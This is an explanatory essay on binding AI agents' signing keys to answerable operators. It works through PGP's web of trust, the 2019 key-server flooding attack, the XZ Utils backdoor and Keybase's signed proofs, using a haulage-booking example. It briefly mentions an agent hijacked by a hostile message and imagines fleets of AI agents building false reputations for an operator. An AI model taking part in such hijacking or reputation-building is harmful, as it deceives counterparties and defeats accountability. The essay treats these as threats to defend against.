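# Tying AI agents' keys to accountable operators: PGP's web of trust, Keybase-style proofs and their limits

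## What it takes to tie an AI agent's key to someone answerable

An AI agent is software, usually driven by a language model, that plans and acts for someone. It books, buys, writes code or negotiates, often with other companies' computers and with nobody watching each step. An agent can sign its messages with a cryptographic key, and any recipient can check the signature. But the check does not reveal the operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and ought to answer for what it does.

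In the early 1990s, people who wanted to exchange signed email with strangers had to work out who owned a key. Two schemes have let users do this without a central authority: PGP's web of trust, in which users sign one another's keys, and later Keybase, whose users post signed proofs on their public accounts. Both schemes served people, and it is an open question how well they would serve agents and the companies behind them.

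Suppose a haulage company, Tarn Freight, deploys a booking agent. One evening the agent contacts the booking system at Port Ellery, where Tarn has never done business, and reserves a crane and a loading bay for forty containers on Thursday. The request carries a valid signature. If the containers never arrive, the port will have paid an idle crew and will want to recover the money from someone. The port's system is the verifier, which means it receives the signed message and has to decide, probably within a second or two, whether to rely on it.

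### Keys, signatures, hashes and certificates

A key pair consists of two long numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The keys are mathematically related, but if they are long enough, nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line booking or a feature film. Changing one character of the booking produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash can therefore stand in for a document, and anyone who kept the hash can check later whether the document has changed.

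To sign a message *m*, the sender's software combines the private key with *m* (in practice usually with the hash of *m*):

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

The verifier then computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns true or false. A sound scheme accepts every signature made with the matching private key. It also makes it infeasible for anyone without that key to produce an *s* that passes for a message that was never signed with it.

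Suppose Port Ellery's system gets "true". This means that somebody or something with access to the private key signed this exact booking at some time, possibly last week, since anyone who copied the message can send it again. The port can deal with that by sending a fresh random number and requiring a signature over it, which shows that the other side can use the key now. This still doesn't show who the other side is, because none of Verify's three inputs is a name that anybody has checked. A swindler can generate a key pair in a moment for free, write "Tarn Freight booking agent" next to it and answer every challenge correctly. A thief who has copied Tarn's real key can also answer every challenge correctly.

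A certificate is a short document containing a public key, a name and dates of validity, signed by an issuer to vouch that the key belongs to the name. Any evidence that a key belongs to a name is called a key binding. The port can check the issuer's signature only if it already has the issuer's public key, and the check is useful only if the port has a reason to trust the issuer. Someone else may vouch for the issuer in turn, but this has to end at a root of trust, a key or institution that the verifier accepts without further proof.

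On the web, the root is normally a certificate authority, an organisation that checks claims to a name and signs certificates for those that pass. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities' public keys, so a laptop can check a website it has never visited. Most website certificates confirm only that the applicant controls a domain name. A careless or compromised authority can also sign a certificate that ties a key to the wrong name.

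### From the booking to the company

Port Ellery needs to trace the booking to the agent that made it, then to the key that signed it, the public name attached to the key, and finally the organisation that a court or regulator can reach. Each step requires different evidence, and none of these tools supplies all of it.

| What needs connecting | Evidence that can connect it | How the connection fails |
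|---|---|---|
| The booking and the key | A digital signature over the booking | The agent acted through a channel that carries no signatures, such as clicks on a web page |
| The key and the agent | Records of where the private key sits and which process can use it | Theft, or several programs using one key |
| The key and a public name | A certificate, another user's signature on the key, or a signed statement on a public account | A false or outdated binding |
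| The public name and an organisation | A company register, a contract, a domain registrar's records | A lapsed domain, a shell company |

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the national identity layer for agents that China's State Information Center and other bodies have built. The paper uses a coarser division than the table, with one link from action to agent and another from agent to "legal principal", and a legal proceeding joins the two. Two links may be enough for a court, but an engineer needs the finer division because a scheme can do very well on one row of the table and contribute nothing to the next. PGP and Keybase work mainly on the third row.

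The requirement in the second row looks trivial but often fails in practice. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key is a secret string that a program presents to a service, and when five programs present the same string, the service cannot tell them apart in its log. NIST, the US standards institute, writes in a post on agent identity that sharing credentials defeats accountability because the service can no longer verify which individual or program is trying to complete the transaction.

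It is also unclear what counts as "the agent". Tarn may run three hundred copies of its booking software at once, and a hostile message may have hijacked one of them. If each copy has its own key, Tarn and the port can single out the hijacked one, which they couldn't do with one key for the whole product. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) assign IDs to instances, each roughly one user's running session with a system, because instances of the same system can behave quite differently.

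Even a complete path doesn't show whether Tarn allowed the booking. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, distinguish authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorization, which determines what that person may do. An agent with a valid key can still overspend its budget. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, a paper on their own company's payment product, add the case of an agent whose signature is valid but covers transaction details different from those a human approved.

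### Who wants identifiers for agents, and why

In 2024, Chan and colleagues made the first full proposal for giving each instance of an AI agent an ID. The ID would include a unique identifier and attributes such as safety documentation, past incidents and links to other instances that the agent created or that created it. In one of their scenarios, an agent malfunctions and spams discussion forums across the web. A forum can revoke the agent's access token, but the agent then moves on to the next site. With an ID, the forums could report the same agent to the company running it, which could shut it down. In another scenario, an agent sets up sub-agents to make scam calls, and investigators follow the linked IDs back to the user. Chan and colleagues admit that police could often trace internet addresses instead, so the ID might only save time in this case. They recommend limited experiments,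 mainly where agents move money or contact people.

The proposal also lists what a recipient needs before believing an ID. The ID must arrive unaltered, its claimed author must be its real author, it must belong to the instance presenting it, and the recipient must trust the author. Encrypted connections protect against alteration. To guard against a forged author, the proposal suggests a digital signature, perhaps with a trusted third party verifying who owns the public key. It leaves aside whether the recipient should trust the author. PGP and Keybase try to answer two questions that the proposal covers only briefly: how a stranger learns whose key it is, and whose word about that should count.

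Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define identity binding as authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to the number plates and registries that associate cars with drivers. Binding would discourage misuse, but they expect it to help honest operators too. Counterparties are more willing to deal when they know they can get redress, much as passengers are more willing to get into a stranger's car when the ride-hailing company has checked the driver. Binding could also supply evidence that an agent entered a contract for a particular principal. Port Ellery would care about both the redress and the evidence.

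South and colleagues want a third party to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user granted the permissions in question. Their design extends login protocols already common on the web. The user signs a delegation token that refers to one token describing the user and another describing the agent, and any service that trusts the user's login provider can check all three. This works if Port Ellery trusts the provider Tarn uses. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes the practical problem behind such designs, which is that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, so nobody can tell afterwards which of the two did what. The white paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains one of the login protocols.

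In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In August, Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system for agents as well as people and devices. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the government did not yet have such a system across its agencies.

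Lawyers want the identifier to lead to a person. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin" identity to mean tying every AI action to some human principal, and compare it to the know-your-customer rules that make banks identify the people behind transactions. They expect resistance because anyone who runs agents risks liability, so even an innocent operator would prefer its agents' actions to be hard to trace. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes an identifier, which establishes that an agent was involved, from a registration, which also ties the agent to a legal person answerable for the activity.

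*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) is the latest statement of the case, and a more guarded one. Flanagan wrote it on 1 December after a meeting of the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. She thinks liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, but points out that some purposes may need no identity at all, since a service can establish that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. She worries about privacy, because an agent's requests can show what a person wanted and under what constraints, such as a flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. Services that exchange information in order to trust the agent could use it to link these requests and identify the person behind them.

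This objection is much weaker for a haulage company reserving a crane than for a private person, and in either case a key can be tied to an identity without making that identity public. In the Chinese design that He and colleagues describe, businesses do not see legal identities. One government agency holds the verified identity and another holds the link to the agent, so an investigator must compel both to learn who is behind an agent. As He and colleagues concede, a state that can compel both agencies can unmask anyone.

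### Six tests

Port Ellery needs answers to six questions, which apply to any scheme for tying keys to operators. They overlap with the "Know Your Agent" checks that *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends to financial firms. Those checks include identifying which legal person is ultimately behind an agent and who can pause or revoke it.

1. Can a stranger check the binding? Port Ellery has no history with Tarn and no mutual acquaintance, and its system must decide from what it can fetch and verify by itself.

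2. Is the binding costly to fake? If a false "Tarn Freight" costs a few cents, a swindler will make a thousand, and one party posing as many is a Sybil attack. Lax checking can even attract the wrong customers. Chan and colleagues recall TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often checked nothing. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

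3. Does the binding end promptly when someone withdraws it? Tarn may discover at noon that a thief has its agent's key. What matters then is when the port next looks. In the Chinese system, gateways that require accountability check credentials on every call, so a revocation bites at the next call. A verifier that checked once in March and kept the result will go on accepting the thief.

4. Does it survive a change of owner? Suppose Tarn sells its booking business, software and keys included. The signatures verify exactly as they did before the sale, while the company that should answer for new bookings has changed. The port needs to learn of the sale, and it also needs to be able to show later who was answerable for a booking made the week before.

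5. Does it cover sub-agents? Tarn's agent may create another agent to handle the customs forms, perhaps on a different company's servers and with a new key. Unless something connects that key to Tarn's, the port is dealing with a stranger again, and one that may have been running for only four seconds.

6. Does it lead to a party that someone can hold to account? He and colleagues observe that one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant. They also warn that a path may end at a definite legal person who is merely a front for the party actually responsible. And a correctly identified principal can still be insolvent, dead or outside the court's jurisdiction, as Arbel and colleagues point out. If Tarn turns out to be a shell company with an empty bank account, Port Ellery will know exactly whom to bill and will still have to pay for the crane itself.

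## How PGP's web of trust works, and how it fared

The American engineer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program for encrypting and signing email, in 1991. To write to each other privately, two people needed each other's public keys, and a stranger who got them to accept a false key could read their messages. Privacy Enhanced Mail, the official standard of the time, relied on a hierarchy of certifying authorities to prevent this. In the manual for the 1992 version of PGP, Zimmermann proposed that users do the checking themselves by signing the keys of people they knew.

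The 1994 edition, *PGP User's Guide, Volume I*, describes the same plan. Each user picks a different set of people, whom Zimmermann calls introducers, and relies on their signatures on other keys. Users also collect signatures on their own keys from a variety of introducers and hand them out with the key, hoping that any recipient will trust at least one or two of the signers. Zimmermann expected this to produce a "decentralized fault-tolerant web of confidence", and he recommended it to people who "prefer to pack their own parachutes".

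### What a key signature certifies

A PGP key comes with at least one user ID, a line of text that normally contains a name and an email address. Anyone who signs the key signs it together with the user ID. Suppose a ferry company, Brack Line, signs the key of Tarn Freight's booking agent. Brack Line certifies that the key belongs to "Tarn Freight bookings" at a particular email address, but not that Tarn pays its bills or that the agent may reserve a crane. The key, its user IDs and other people's signatures form one certificate, which may also include subkeys, extra keys that the owner uses for signing or encryption.

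PGP distinguishes between validity and trust. A key is valid if it belongs to the party named on it. Trust, in PGP's narrow sense, concerns whether the verifier should rely on that party's signatures on other people's keys. Port Ellery can be certain that a key is Brack Line's and still ignore every signature Brack Line makes. The software calculates validity, but only the user can supply the trust ratings. In Zimmermann's version, these are "untrusted", "marginally trusted" and "completely trusted", with "unknown" for everyone else. He advises users to rate competence as well as integrity, since an honest colleague who signs keys without checking them makes a poor introducer.

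Trust in this sense doesn't pass from one person to the next. If a user trusts Alice's signatures, and Alice trusts Charlie's, the user can still disregard Charlie's. Zimmermann also considered the trust ratings confidential, so PGP leaves them out when it copies a key for someone else. The signatures, however, are public. *SoK* (2020), a review of PGP's standards and their problems, objects that the public directories of keys exposed every user's social network. The signatures on a company's key could amount to a public list of its business partners.

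### GnuPG's rule, applied to Tarn's key

Most people who use PGP today use GnuPG, a free program that follows OpenPGP, the open standard based on Zimmermann's program. GnuPG's *How to change the configuration* gives the default thresholds: one completely trusted introducer or three marginally trusted ones, and a chain of at most five steps. Let *f* be the number of fully trusted introducers who have signed a key *K*, and *m* the number of marginally trusted ones. Then

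*K* is valid if the user has signed it personally, or *f* ≥ 1, or *m* ≥ 3,

provided that the chain of signatures from the user's own key to *K* has no more than five steps. An introducer's signature counts only if the introducer's own key is valid. The user's own key is valid by assumption, so the calculation begins there and works outwards. Each verifier is therefore its own root of trust.

Suppose the security officer at Port Ellery has met people from Brack Line, the insurer Quill Marine and the customs broker Oster, and has signed their keys. She thinks they are all fairly careful, so she rates each as marginally trusted. Tarn's key then arrives with signatures attached.

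| Who has signed Tarn's key | *f* | *m* | GnuPG's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brack Line and Quill Marine | 0 | 2 | Not valid |
| Brack Line, Quill Marine and Oster | 0 | 3 | Valid |
| One introducer whom the port trusts fully | 1 | 0 | Valid |

The thresholds are conventions that users can change. In the 1994 guide, PGP counts two marginally trusted signatures as one fully trusted one, so Brack Line and Quill Marine would have been enough. Nobody derived either number from data on how often introducers make mistakes.

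The longer the chain, the more introducers the verifier has to rate. A chain of five steps has four introducers between the port and Tarn, and the officer must have rated all four, because trusting one introducer doesn't mean trusting the next. Port Ellery's system has a second or two to decide about a booking, so she must have rated them beforehand, though she has probably never met them.

GnuPG's default settings support trust signatures, which later versions of PGP introduced. With a trust signature, the signer declares that a key's owner may act as an introducer, down to a stated depth and optionally for only one domain name. The port's officer could give one to Tarn's security office, limited to Tarn's domain. The port's software would then accept any agent key that the office signs under that domain and ignore the office's signatures on other keys. This suits a company with many agents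 much better than signing their keys one at a time, but somebody at the port still has to establish that the office's own key belongs to Tarn.

The rule also counts keys regardless of who owns them. Suppose each of the three introducers has a one in ten chance of certifying a false Tarn key. If they decide independently, the chance that all three do so is one in a thousand. If a single holding company owns all three and one clerk signs for them, the chance is still one in ten. GnuPG reports "valid" either way, because a certificate contains no information about common ownership.

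Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, consider an attacker, Mallory, who tries to exploit this by creating many false identities and using them to sign a fake key for Bob. They think the attack is unlikely to succeed, because the software ignores a signature unless the verifier has manually given its maker a trust rating, and few people would do that for strangers. They are right about a careful person with a dozen acquaintances, but manual ratings don't protect the port against the holding company, since the port's officer rated all three firms herself and didn't know that they had one owner. Their argument would also fail if the port, with thousands of counterparties to rate, had a program assign the ratings.

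### Checking a key in person

A signature on a key is only as reliable as the signer's check of the owner's identity. PGP users traditionally do this check face to face. Each person brings a fingerprint, a hash of their public key short enough to read aloud or print on a slip of paper. They compare fingerprints and look at each other's passports. Afterwards, each signs the other's key and emails the signed key to the address in its user ID, which tests whether the owner controls that address. Dozens of people have done this together at key-signing parties held at conferences.

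GnuPG lets signers record how carefully they checked that a key belongs to its claimed owner. Level 3 is for an extensive check, such as meeting the owner, seeing a passport and exchanging emails, and level 2 is for a casual one. Level 1 means that the signer believes the key is the owner's but could not or did not verify it, which can be appropriate when the owner uses a pseudonym. Level 0, the default, makes no particular claim. Under the manual, each signer decides what "casual" and "extensive" mean.

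By default, GnuPG disregards level 1 signatures but always accepts level 0. Oddly, this means a signature is ignored if the signer admits to having checked nothing, but counts in full if the signer leaves the question blank. Port Ellery's officer cannot tell from a level 0 signature whether Brack Line inspected Tarn's papers for an hour or signed without looking at them.

An AI agent has no passport, so a Tarn employee would have to bring the fingerprint of the agent's key to the meeting. The employee's passport would show who they are, but not that they work for Tarn or that Tarn has authorised them to present keys on its behalf, and neither of GnuPG's examples of a check covers this. A careful signer would want to see an extract from a company register and phone Tarn's head office. Tarn also runs three hundred copies of its agent, so a separate meeting for each would be impractical. In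 practice, outsiders would check one company key, and the company would use that key to sign the agents' keys. They would then depend on Tarn's records for the link between each key and each agent.

### How much of the web was connected

For most of PGP's history, people found each other's keys on key servers, public directories where anyone could upload a certificate. Ulrich and colleagues modified the key servers' software to download the whole database as it stood in December 2009. They treated each key as a point and each signature as an arrow from the signer's key to the signed key.

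Of the database's 2,725,504 keys, only 325,410 (12%) were valid and had given or received a valid signature. Some of the others had expired or been revoked, but most had never exchanged signatures with anyone, so no verifier could reach them through the web of trust.

Even among the owners of these 325,410 keys, most could make little use of the web. Ulrich and colleagues looked for strongly connected components, groups in which a chain of signatures leads from every key to every other. The largest had 44,952 keys, which was 14% of the web and under 2% of the database. Chains also led from it to about 92,000 keys outside it, but none led back. The other components were tiny, and hardly any had links with one another. Ulrich and colleagues therefore advise newcomers to get a signature from a member of the largest component as soon as possible.

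GnuPG also limits chains to five steps, but the average distance between two keys in the large component was 6.07 steps.

| Longest chain allowed | Keys within reach, for three-quarters of the component's members |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 3,300 or fewer |
| 4 steps | 16,300 or fewer |
| 5 steps | 30,500 or fewer |

Ulrich and colleagues conclude that about 40,000 of 45,000 keys were reachable within five steps, but 40,100 was the most that any key reached in their measurements. They also point out that these numbers are upper limits. The servers recorded signatures but not the private trust ratings, and a chain is useless to a verifier who hasn't rated the introducers along it.

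Few keys had the redundant chains that protect against a single careless introducer. Keys in the component had a little over nine signatures from other members on average, but a few very popular keys raised the average, and the great majority had only one or two. Those keys could not meet GnuPG's condition *m* ≥ 3, which spreads the risk over several introducers, so a verifier had to trust one person completely.

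The web had grown by March 2015, but the pattern was much the same. The servers held 3.8 million distinct user IDs, and the largest component had 59,466 keys. Only 38.7% of the distances between its keys were five steps or fewer. The component was also vulnerable, because attackers could easily break some old keys on the servers and use them to certify forgeries. About 70% of the component's keys could start a chain leading to such a forgery, for a user who accepted chains of five steps and trusted every introducer along them. A limit of three steps reduced this to 8% but put most of the component out of reach. Port Ellery would also have to choose between reaching more strangers and relying on fewer of them.

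The web held together well when keys dropped out. In the 2009 data, Ulrich and colleagues had to delete 14,000 keys at random before the large component shrank to half its size, so ordinary expiry did little damage. Removing the 240 best-connected keys still left a component of 40,000. The web had hubs, including three certificate authorities that had signed about 4,200 of the component's keys, but 42,455 keys stayed connected when Ulrich and colleagues removed the keys of all three. *SoK* claims that the web was a "small world" network which in the end produced the same kinds of trust as a centralised system, but its structure was decentralised, even if many users relied on a few famous names to find their way through it.

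Signatures are probably scarce more because of the effort involved than because of any flaw in the mathematics. The GnuPG manual describes signing keys and rating introducers as time-consuming, and adds, on anecdotal evidence, that even security-conscious users rarely do it thoroughly. They tend to accept the first key they see and become suspicious only if it changes. GnuPG has an experimental setting that works this way, called trust on first use, but the manual describes its guarantees as significantly weaker than the web of trust's. It would not help Port Ellery with Tarn's first booking, because the port would have no earlier key to compare.

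### The flooding attack of 2019

The key servers failed in 2019 because of a decision from the early 1990s. PGP's developers feared that repressive governments would force key server operators to replace genuine certificates with false ones. Robert Hansen, who has been part of the PGP community since 1992 and maintains GnuPG's FAQ, recalls in a 2019 statement that they decided the servers should never delete anything. Servers around the world regularly compared their directories, so if a government made one operator remove or alter a certificate, the others would restore it.

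The same rule applied to signatures. Anyone could sign another person's certificate and upload the result without the owner's consent, and the servers would keep the signature permanently. If the signer later revoked it, the servers kept the original and added a second signature that cancelled it. The OpenPGP standard didn't limit the number of signatures on a certificate. The servers could handle about 150,000 per certificate, but GnuPG could handle far fewer.

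In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers exploited this by attaching tens of thousands of bogus signatures to the certificates of Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, another prominent contributor to OpenPGP. The servers copied the certificates to one another as they would any update, and neither the two men nor the server operators could remove the signatures. When a user's software fetched a routine update of either certificate, GnuPG became too slow to use, often without any sign of which certificate was the cause.

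In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* (2019), Gillmor reported that his own certificate had acquired about 55,000 signatures and grown to 17 megabytes, and that GnuPG usually could no longer import it from the servers. When a copy was imported, checking one of his signatures on a piece of software took 145 seconds of processor time, when it would normally take much less than one. Hansen's certificate had nearly 150,000 signatures. *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) soon listed ten flooded certificates, including one belonging to the Tor Browser developers and another belonging to Zimmermann.

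Hansen worried most about Linux systems, many of which use GnuPG to check that software updates are genuine. If someone flooded a supplier's certificate, administrators who refreshed their keys would no longer be able to install updates. Users could protect themselves by not refreshing, but they would then miss revocation certificates, which owners use to warn that a key is no longer safe.

The attackers made genuine certificates too slow to check, with almost no effort and without stealing keys or deceiving anyone about identity. A rival of Tarn's could have done the same to Tarn's certificate, and a port that decides within two seconds would have rejected the booking long before its software finished checking the certificate.

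PGP's developers had known of the weakness for more than a decade, and Hansen explains why they had not repaired it. The server software had started as a proof of concept for a doctoral thesis, in an uncommon programming language, and nobody in the community felt qualified to overhaul it. The rule against deletion was built into the whole design. And because no one was in charge of the network, every operator would have had to agree to upgrade. The developers had chosen this arrangement so that a government would have no single operator to pressure.

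### What replaced the servers

Hansen and Gillmor both directed users to a new server, keys.openpgp.org, which does not belong to the old network. It started with a copy of the old network's keys. It publishes a user ID only after the owner of the email address has confirmed it, and it passes on revocations and new subkeys. At launch it distributed no third-party signatures. This stopped flooding, but it also withheld the signatures that make up the web of trust. A port that fetched Tarn's key from the new server would have learned that someone who could read Tarn's email had confirmed the address, but not that Brack Line, Quill Marine and Oster had vouched for the key. GnuPG would have had none of their signatures to count when applying its rule.

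GnuPG's developers made a similar choice. From version 2.2.17, also released in 2019, the program ignored other people's signatures when it imported a key from a key server, and the current manual still lists this as the default for ordinary key servers. *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* reports that Arch Linux, a volunteer-run version of Linux, reversed the change in its own copy of GnuPG because it broke the chain of signatures that Arch still relied on to authenticate its software.

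Web Key Directory, which GnuPG now checks by default, is another way to find keys without introducers. The owner of a domain publishes keys for the email addresses under it. Tarn could publish its agents' keys this way on its website, and the port could fetch them automatically. The port would then rely on whoever controls Tarn's domain, and on the companies that register domains and certify websites.

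The owner of a key can still send the signatures on it to a verifier. Zimmermann's guide recommended from the beginning that the signer return the signed key to its owner, who would add the signature to a collection and hand out the whole set. This prevents flooding because the owner decides which signatures to include. Tarn could attach its three signatures to every first booking. But if Quill Marine later withdrew its signature, Tarn would have an incentive to leave out the withdrawal, and the port would have to ask Quill Marine directly.

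### The Linux kernel's keyring

Linux kernel developers still run a web of trust. They keep their keys in a public repository, with diagrams that show how each key connects to that of Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel and heads its development. According to *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, a new key must carry at least one signature from someone whose key is already in the repository, so that the maintainers can trace every key back to Torvalds. Applicants can use a map to find a nearby developer who can sign. They then email the key to an address with a public archive, which leaves a record of who asked to join and when.

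The admission rule sets no maximum chain length, but the instructions tell users to give full trust only to Torvalds's key. Under GnuPG's rule, only keys that Torvalds or the user has signed directly then become valid. A script can update the user's collection every night, after checking that one of these valid keys signed the latest version of the repository. By default, it refreshes keys the user already has but adds no new ones. For account holders at kernel.org, the site that hosts the kernel's source code, a direct signature from any one of six senior developers is enough.

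This arrangement avoids several of the public web's problems. The repository's maintainers decide what enters it, so nobody can flood it. It keeps the keys' signatures, which the new public server leaves out. The chains that matter have at most two steps, from the user to Torvalds and from Torvalds to the developer. A user needs to rate only one introducer, whom everybody in the project already knows.

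In return, the kernel developers have given up part of Zimmermann's plan. He wanted each user's chains of trust to start with that user, whereas the kernel developers' chains all start with Torvalds. They accept this because he already has the last word on what goes into the kernel. Shipping has nobody in that position, and a port in Chile and a haulier in Poland would struggle to agree on whose key to start from. The kernel's scheme may itself be replaced, as the Linux Foundation has proposed a successor.

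### XZ Utils and a patient impostor

A small project with a known maintainer can still trust the wrong person. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in almost every version of Linux. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. In 2022 several other accounts, which nobody could later connect to real people, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to share the work. Jia Tan gradually became a co-maintainer and began publishing releases.

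In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of XZ Utils that contained a backdoor. On systems where it worked, the holder of a particular private key could run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, before most widely used versions of Linux had adopted the new releases.

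Jia Tan had signed both releases with a PGP key, and the signatures were correct. The key belonged to the same Jia Tan who had been contributing for more than two years, so in PGP's terms the binding between key and name was sound. But the name didn't identify a real person. Whoever used it had built a reputation through years of good work, and that reputation gave them the power to publish software that millions of computers would install.

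Collin gave Jia Tan authority because of the work, not a chain of signatures, so the affair was not a failure of key-signing. A meeting in person might have helped, because someone would have had to show a face and a passport. That puts off many impostors, though perhaps not an intelligence service that can issue passports. But many volunteers never meet their colleagues, and some have good reasons to use a pseudonym.

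The deception took more than two years of skilled work for a single target. An operator with a fleet of AI agents could build hundreds of such reputations at once, with each agent making small deliveries on time for as long as necessary. That would make an operator's record a less reliable basis for judging it. If Port Ellery's introducers sign for companies because past dealings went well, they might well sign for one whose reputation was built this way.

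### The case for small webs

People who still use PGP's web of trust can answer much of this criticism. The scheme was never meant to let everybody verify everybody. Ulrich and colleagues conclude that it is likely to be quite effective within small neighbourhoods, especially for people who sign keys often. Users can judge introducers sensibly when the chains are short and run through people they know. Someone looking for the right John Smith can also pick the one who shares their acquaintances.

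Their data offer some support for this. They used algorithms to divide the large component into communities, which together included nearly all of its keys. Many communities matched a country's domain or, less often, a single organisation's. With one algorithm, the signatures in about 40% of the communities dated from within 30 days of each other, as one would expect after a key-signing party. With another, the figure was only 12% to 14%. Ulrich and colleagues therefore conclude only tentatively that real social ties lay behind the signatures.

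The communities that kept their webs after 2019 are better evidence. The developers of the Linux kernel, Arch Linux and Debian work on shared projects and have a reason to keep their keyrings in order. Debian, which like Arch is a volunteer-run version of Linux, has had trouble with developers' lapsed email addresses. In each project, somebody looks after the list of keys, and the members know one another's work. The flooding attack destroyed a public directory that accepted anything from anyone, and a keyring with a curator doesn't need such a directory. Defenders of the web of trust can fairly reply to the XZ Utils case that no system for checking keys can reveal what a trusted colleague intends to do.

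The freight trade could copy these projects. Forty ports and a few hundred hauliers might form an association, meet once a year to check company keys and publish a common keyring. If both were members, Port Ellery could verify Tarn's key in a fraction of a second, and a swindler would have to deceive people who know the trade. The association would have to pay someone to keep the keyring, decide whom to admit and remove members who go bankrupt or cheat. It would do much of what a certificate authority does, but its members could vote its officers out. A haulier from outside the association would still have no chain of signatures to show on its first booking.

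## How Keybase ties keys to public accounts and an append-only record

A haulier that no introducer knows may still have a website, a GitHub page or ten years of posts on Twitter. Keybase, which Chris Coyne and Max Krohn launched in February 2014, relies on such accounts instead of PGP's introducers. It is a public directory in which users connect their keys to accounts that other people already recognise. According to *Server*, part of Keybase's documentation, the aim was to let anyone get the right key for a person without speaking to them first.

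In a 2016 talk, *Keybase and PGP*, Krohn recalled two worries about PGP's key servers. A server could withhold revocations, and a user who had proved to one server that they owned an email address could not pass the proof on to anyone else. Keybase's proofs are therefore public posts, which anyone can fetch and check. To expose withheld revocations, Keybase keeps users' statements in an append-only record, from which nobody can remove a statement without leaving evidence.

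### One proof, step by step

Suppose Tarn Freight has the Keybase username tarnfreight and wants to show that it also runs the account @TarnFreight on Twitter (now X).

1. Tarn's client, the Keybase program on its computer, writes a statement and signs it with Tarn's private key. As O'Connor (2017), in *Looking up public keys on public sites*, explained while working at Keybase, the statement contains both usernames, the hash of Tarn's previous statement and a hash that summarises the whole directory.
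2. The client sends the signed statement to Keybase's server, and Tarn posts it from @TarnFreight. A tweet is too short for the full statement, so Tarn tweets the statement's hash in a fixed form of words.
3. When Port Ellery looks up Tarn, the server sends the port's client Tarn's signed statements and the address of the tweet. The client confirms that the address belongs to @TarnFreight, fetches the tweet from Twitter itself and compares the hashes.
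4. The client checks the signature on the statement with Tarn's public key.

Sites display posts differently, so the client follows a separate script for each one. Keybase's *Proof Verification Language* allows several scripts per site, in case the site is testing a new layout, and the client accepts the proof if any script succeeds.

The client has to check that the statement is signed with the key and that it appears on the account. Anyone can sign a statement that names @TarnFreight, but only someone with access to that account can post it there. And if Tarn posted a public key without a signature from the matching private key, it could claim another company's key as its own.

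If the checks succeed, the port has good evidence that one party controls the key, the Keybase account and the Twitter account at the time of checking. The signature and the tweet themselves show only that the party controlled all three when it made the proof. The port infers that it still does because the tweet is still there, and a new owner of the Twitter account could have deleted it. Keybase acknowledges that the party may be an attacker who has broken into both accounts. The checks also don't show whether @TarnFreight belongs to a registered company called Tarn Freight.

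After checking the proofs, the Keybase client displays the accounts it has verified and prompts the user to confirm that this is the person they wanted. Someone writing to a friend will recognise the friend's Twitter name, but Port Ellery's booking system has no prior information about Tarn. Somebody at the port must enter Tarn's account or domain in advance, or the system must get it from a source the port trusts, such as a trade directory. With a proof, the port can establish whose account it is dealing with instead of whose key, which is often easier.

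### The signature chain

Keybase keeps each user's statements in order, as a signature chain. If *B*ₙ is the *n*th statement with everything attached to it, then

*B*ₙ = (content, *n*, hash of *B*ₙ₋₁, latest summary of the directory)

and the user signs each *B*ₙ with a key that is valid at that point in the chain. Krohn went through an example link by link in a 2019 lecture at MIT. A similar chain for Tarn, leaving out the keys that Keybase uses for encryption, might look like this.

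| Link | Content | Signed with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The account tarnfreight begins with key A, on an office laptop | A |
| 2 | Key B, on a second office computer, joins the account | A and B |
| 3 | tarnfreight is @TarnFreight on Twitter | A |
| 4 | tarnfreight controls Tarn's domain | B |
| 5 | Key A is revoked, because someone has lost the laptop | B |
| 6 | Key C, on the server that runs the booking agent, joins the account | B and C |

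The port's client reads the chain from the beginning and keeps a list of valid keys. The list is A after link 1, A and B after link 2, B alone after link 5, and B and C after link 6. If the booking is signed with C, the client accepts it as Tarn's. A new key must sign the link that adds it, so Tarn cannot add someone else's key.

The client checks each link against the keys that were valid when Tarn added it. Link 3 therefore still counts after Tarn revokes A, so Tarn doesn't need to tweet again. Keybase contrasts this with PGP, where a user who loses a device holding a copy of the master key has to revoke the whole key and start again.

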